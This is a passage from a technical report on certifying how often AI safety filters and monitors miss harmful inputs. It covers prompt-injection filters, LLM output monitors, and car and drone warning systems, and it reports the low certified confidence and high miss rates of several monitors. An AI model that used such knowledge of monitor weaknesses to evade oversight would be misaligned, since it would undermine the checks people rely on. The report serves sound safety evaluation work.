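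The Bayesian certificate has a different meaning from the others in this reference because it relies on the prior to keep false certificates rare. A filter with a miss rate just above 1 in 10,000 passes the 7,548-example test 47 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent under the other certificates. If an assessor tests many filters this way and is right that 90 percent of them miss at most one in a million, at most about 5 percent of the certificates are false. If only half of the filters are that good and the rest are just above the target, 32 percent of the certificates are false.

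A single miss can also turn the saving in examples into an increase. If the prior allows for a perfect filter, the worst case puts the whole 90 percent at a miss rate of zero, which one miss rules out. The assessor can recover only by having stated beforehand that no filter is perfect. With a minimum possible miss rate of one in a billion, the developer needs about 122,600 examples after one miss, compared with 47,437 for the exact binomial limit.

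Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem for classifiers that make both false alarms and misses. If an assessor rules out a total error rate of zero but allows that one kind of error might never happen, a single error of a known kind can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. Setting a separate minimum rate for each kind of error avoids this. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred can end up more confident than one who also knows which kind it was, so leaving out that detail is not a cautious choice.

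The worst prior also depends on the quantity being calculated. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure for some future period, not confidence in a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another gives overly optimistic results.

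### Where would 90 percent confidence come from?

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be as safe as their designers intended. They also point to simple backup systems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Salako and Muhammad add formal interviews designed to make experts' judgments transparent and less prone to bias.

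Engineers cannot yet prove that a learned filter recognises harmful requests, and the Gemini probe that its developers selected had a miss rate of 8.58 percent. It would therefore be hard to defend being 90 percent sure that a new filter misses at most one in a million. A less extreme belief reduces the number of examples needed by less, or not at all. An assessor who is 80 percent sure of a miss rate of at most 1 in 20,000 needs about 31,000 clean examples, which is more than the conventional test requires.

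Because developers retrain filters often, an assessor could also use evidence from an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues study this approach for a car that has already driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, those miles count in full. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version's 69 million. Past a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the number of miles the new one needs, because it makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is worse.

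The calculation also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor express doubt about independence too. Their model has one parameter for the failure rate and another for the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a long run without failures provides no more evidence than one success. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

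Doubt about whether the tests are independent can eventually make further clean results lower confidence. If the assessor moves 1 of the 10 percentage points of doubt to the possibility that the tests are perfectly correlated and the miss rate is just above the target, the number of clean examples needed for 95 percent confidence rises from about 7,550 to about 8,900. But after about 1.6 million clean examples, confidence falls below 95 percent again. By then, even a filter that missed one in a million would probably have missed something, whereas if the tests are perfectly correlated, a long clean run is as likely as a short one. The 2022 paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* reports the same pattern when the initial evidence is weak.

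Calibration data can contradict an optimistic prior only if it contains misses, and it may contain none even when the filter has a hidden cluster of them. A filter as weak on very long prompts as the Gemini probe reaches a miss rate of about one in a million if just 1 in 880,000 harmful requests is that long. The 90 percent belief therefore amounts to near-certainty that no such weakness exists, even in very rare traffic. If 1 in 8,800 harmful requests were that long, misses on them alone would reach the target rate, but a calibration set of 7,550 would contain no such request 42 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a set of 29,956.

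## What miss rates have safety classifiers been certified at so far?

Researchers have certified language-model safety filters at miss rates of 10 to 30 percent, and have calibrated warning systems for cars and robots to targets of 2 to 20 percent. The strictest target, 2 percent, is 200 times the running target of 1 in 10,000. The filter study reserved 140 to 903 harmful examples per dataset for certification, and the car and robot studies used 25 to 70. Even the largest set could not have certified a miss rate below 0.25 percent, and the filters missed too many attacks to be certified at that rate.

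### Filters made from a language model and an instruction

Jawad and colleagues certify filters in which a language model blocks or allows a text according to a written instruction. Two of their four datasets contain prompt injections, which are commands meant to take over an AI system. In BIPIA, the attacker hides the command in outside material that the system reads, and in Deepset, the attacker types it directly. The other two datasets test whether a filter detects replies that leak a system's confidential instructions or someone's personal data. All the certificates have 90 percent confidence.

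The table shows the lowest miss rate that each dataset could have certified if the filter had missed nothing.

| Dataset | Malicious examples for certification | Lowest limit, one fixed instruction | Lowest limit, choosing among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 903 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Deepset | 149 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Leaked instructions | 140 | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Personal data | 889 | 0.26% | 0.59% |

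Choosing among 20 instructions raises the lowest miss-rate limit that can be certified by a factor of 2.3, because each instruction is allowed only a twentieth of the 10 percent failure probability. To meet the report's running target, a developer would need 23,025 examples to certify one instruction and 52,981 to choose among 20.

The actual targets were much looser, at 10, 20 and 30 percent for prompt injection and 30 percent for leaks. CPS, the simpler of the two methods, generates 20 instructions from training data and computes a Clopper–Pearson limit for each. Of the instructions whose limits meet the target, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of benign inputs. The prompt-injection tests combined two language models, two datasets and three targets, for a total of 12 settings. In four of them, none of the 20 instructions had a limit that met the target.

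Jawad and colleagues suggest two possible causes, a shortage of examples and a pool with no instruction good enough, and both seem to have contributed. With GPT-5.4 mini on BIPIA, CPS certified nothing at 10 or 20 percent. The 20 percent target allows at most 149 misses in 903 examples, so all 20 instructions must have missed at least 150. They would therefore have failed the 10 percent target, which allows only 67 misses, even without the correction for multiple candidates. CPS later certified one of the same instructions at 30 percent, and it missed 17 percent of attacks in the final test. Without the correction, the 20 percent target would have allowed 164 misses, and that instruction might well have passed.

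The other two failures were on Deepset at the 10 percent target, where an instruction can miss at most 5 of the 149 examples and still pass. One of the instructions for GPT-4o mini missed 5 percent of attacks in the final test, but CPS could not certify it at 10 percent. An instruction with a true miss rate of 5 percent has a 24 percent chance of staying within 5 misses. Without the correction, it could miss up to 9 and would have a 79 percent chance of passing.

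The second method, CRISP, found a certifiable instruction in each of the 12 settings by rewriting instructions in response to earlier results. If done carelessly, this rewriting would tailor the instructions to the certification examples and invalidate the certificate. CRISP therefore restricts what information about those examples the rewriting step receives.

1. Compute a limit from the training examples, and reject the instruction if that limit is above the target.
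2. Otherwise, compute a second limit from the certification examples.
3. If the second limit is lower, report only the first one.
4. If it is not, report a rounded result and deduct from a fixed budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

The reported limit depends on the smaller training set, which raises the lowest miss rate CRISP can certify. BIPIA has 301 malicious training examples, so the limit could not be below about 1.1 percent even for an instruction that missed none of them.

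Every certified instruction met its target on the final test examples. Jawad and colleagues also redrew the BIPIA data 50 times. CRISP issued 49 certificates at a 20 percent target and 50 at a 30 percent target, and the test miss rate was always within the target. The test miss rates averaged 9 and 15 percent, respectively, about half the targets. The redraws came from the same collection and shared many examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 fresh samples.

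Stricter miss-rate targets led to many more false alarms. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA, the instruction that CRISP certified at a 10 percent miss rate blocked 42 percent of benign inputs, while the one certified at 30 percent blocked 14 percent. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, also blocked 14 percent of benign inputs and missed 15 percent of attacks, but its miss rate was not certified. Google's Model Armor blocked only 2 percent of benign inputs but missed 94 percent of attacks.

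### Warning systems for cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested their conformal rule on two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and a larger one from Lyft. A program predicted where nearby vehicles would go, and the system warned the driver if one was likely to come too close. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 dangerous situations from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft. The miss rates, averaged over 100 random splits, were within 1 or 2 percentage points of the chosen targets, such as 5 percent. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was well below 1 percent.

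Miss rates vary widely between splits around these averages. For a 4 percent target on the Lyft data, Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0019 in the miss rate, which they consider very low. But the standard deviation is the square root of that, or 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. With about 50 dangerous situations for calibration and a similar number for testing, chance alone would give a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, so the result supports their view that failures are not strongly correlated. It also shows that the miss rate at any one threshold can be far from the average. Even with no misses, 50 examples could certify a miss rate no lower than 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, and 70 could certify one no lower than 4.2 percent.

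Their second experiment simulated a robot trying to pick up objects. A neural network estimated the chance that each grasp would succeed, and the system had to warn of failures. With a 5 percent target, it missed 5 percent of failures and gave false alarms on 11 percent of successful grasps. With a 10 percent target, it missed 10 percent of failures and gave false alarms on 4 percent of successful grasps. Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimates with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90 and 95 percent.

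*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) used as few as 25 unsafe examples. An observer stopped any drone flight that looked unsafe, and the system recorded the drone's position and motion at that moment. On later flights, the system warned when the drone's position and motion were close enough to those recorded at one of the stops.

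With so few examples, setting some aside for calibration limits how low a miss rate the developer can guarantee. If 10 of the 25 were held out, the lowest average miss rate the developer could guarantee would be 1/11, or 9.1 percent. Feldman and colleagues instead use full conformal prediction, which holds no examples back, and prove that a classifier based on the distance to the nearest example avoids the retraining this method normally requires. The developer measures the distance from each unsafe example to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and uses the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cut-off, where n is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the target miss rate. Because all 25 examples are used for calibration, the lowest average miss rate the developer can guarantee falls to 1/26, or 3.8 percent.

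In one simulation, the drone's controller crashed on 52 percent of flights. With a target miss rate of 20 percent, ending each flight at the first warning cut the crash rate to 4 percent (2 of 50 flights, with a 95 percent upper limit of 12 percent). The guarantee allows unwarned crashes on up to 20 percent of the 52 percent, or 10.4 percent of all flights, on average over calibration sets.

Another simulation shows how a change in behaviour can invalidate such a guarantee. Feldman and colleagues altered the controller so that it always steered around the states the system would flag. The drone still crashed on 36 percent of flights, because it now flew along the edges of the flagged region, where crashes were more likely. When they instead kept the original controller until a warning and then switched to a backup that steered towards earlier safe flights, the crash rate fell to 6 percent.

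The target miss rate for tests with a real drone was 9.6 percent. It was set by labelling 100 simulated flights, 52 of which were judged unsafe, and dividing the desired overall failure rate of about 5 percent by 52 percent.

### Monitors that stop a model while it is writing

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate a monitor that checks a language model's output as it appears. A second model scores the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. In the tests on harmful conversations, they guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate. They control the miss rate only on mathematics problems, where a miss is a wrong solution that raises no alarm.

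When used to limit false alarms on mathematics problems, thresholds with an average guarantee and thresholds with a high-confidence guarantee both stayed within their limits. The average guarantee let the monitor catch more wrong solutions and raise alarms slightly earlier. One set of tests used false-alarm targets from 5 to 50 percent, which are loose enough that a few dozen examples are sufficient for either guarantee.

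A more complex competing method, e-valuator, has to estimate how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed. One version of it exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5 and 10 percent on solutions by Mistral 7B, the weaker of the two models tested.

Certifying a miss rate takes more attempts when the monitored model solves more of the problems, because only its wrong solutions count. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent of the problems and Mistral solved 26 percent. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 wrong solutions, which would take about 100,000 attempts by Claude or 13,500 by Mistral.

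A monitor can meet its false-alarm target and still miss most harmful conversations. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, gives approximate figures for a 20 percent false-alarm target with the average guarantee. The monitor caught about 99.5 percent of harmful outputs in one dataset, using a scoring model trained for that dataset. It caught only about 32 percent of harmful conversations in another, using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

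### Clean runs on public test suites

Developers also test language models on public collections of prompts. For eight of these, Kaur calculates the 95 percent upper limit on a model's rate of harmful outputs if the test finds none. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of attacks, the limit is 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. The largest collection, with 2,100 prompts, would give a limit of 0.14 percent, but it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Another contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too often. Kaur compares all eight on one scale because people cite them to support the same kind of claim, that a model is safe to deploy.

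These limits apply to a model's outputs, not to a classifier's misses. A model may refuse a harmful request that its filter let through. If it refused all 520 AdvBench prompts, the run would show no harmful outputs even if the filter had flagged none of the prompts. To certify the filter, the tester would have to record the filter's decision on each prompt.

Kaur also derives the lowest harm rate that a test of feasible size can address. The test compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is only half of p. For a clean run on N independent prompts to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of F, p must be at least about

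2 ln F / N.

With 100,000 prompts, this is 1 in 72,000 for a twofold cut and about 1 in 10,900 for a hundredfold cut. According to Kaur, the required cut depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to cut those odds a hundredfold.

By this standard, a budget of 100,000 independent prompts is just enough for a rate of 1 in 10,000, since a hundredfold cut takes 92,097 prompts. That budget is 48 times the size of the largest suite in the audit. With the 903 malicious examples in BIPIA, even a twofold cut is possible only for rates above about 1 in 650.

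A skilled attack campaign can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as a clean run on about 4,400 prompts when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. However, the tester needs a model already known to be unsafe to establish the 90 percent figure. The result is also evidence about whether the model is safe, and does not give an upper limit on a miss rate.

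Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates in the audit are assumptions and that the boundary depends on roughly independent trials. The boundary would move if adaptive attacks found rare harms more efficiently than the formula implies. The prompts also may not represent real use well. Prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of attacks, resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary conversations. Real attacks would be a more relevant comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

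### Disclosures by AI laboratories

A reader needs both the number of misses and the number of trials to compute an exact upper limit on the miss rate. A reported miss rate of 1 percent could mean 1 miss in 100, with an upper limit of 4.7 percent, or 100 in 10,000, with an upper limit of 1.2 percent. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both numbers. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated.

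The Claude 2 model card, one of the nine, reports 4 failures among 328 prompts. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 2.8 percent, which is 277 times the target miss rate used in this report. This limit applies to how often prompts drew a harmful response from the model, so it cannot certify a classifier's miss rate.

### Distance from one in ten thousand

More examples alone would not have brought the certified filters to the target used throughout this report. To have a 50 percent chance of passing the zero-miss test, a classifier must miss no more than about 1 in 43,000 harmful inputs. The best filter on BIPIA, CRISP with GPT-5.4 mini, missed about 1 in 100 attacks in the final test and blocked 22 percent of benign inputs.

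| System | Harmful examples | Target miss rate | Guarantee | Target as a multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection filter, BIPIA | 903 | 10–30% | 90% confidence | 1,000–3,000 |
| Prompt-injection filter, Deepset | 149 | 10–30% | 90% confidence | 1,000–3,000 |
| Filter for leaked instructions | 140 | 30% | 90% confidence | 3,000 |
| Filter for personal data | 889 | 30% | 90% confidence | 3,000 |
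| Driver alerts, nuScenes | 50–70 | 5% | Average | 500 |
| Driver alerts, Lyft | about 50 | 2–10% | Average | 200–1,000 |
| Drone crash warnings, simulated | 25 | 20% | Average | 2,000 |
| Drone safety region for real flights | 52 | 9.6% | Average | 960 |
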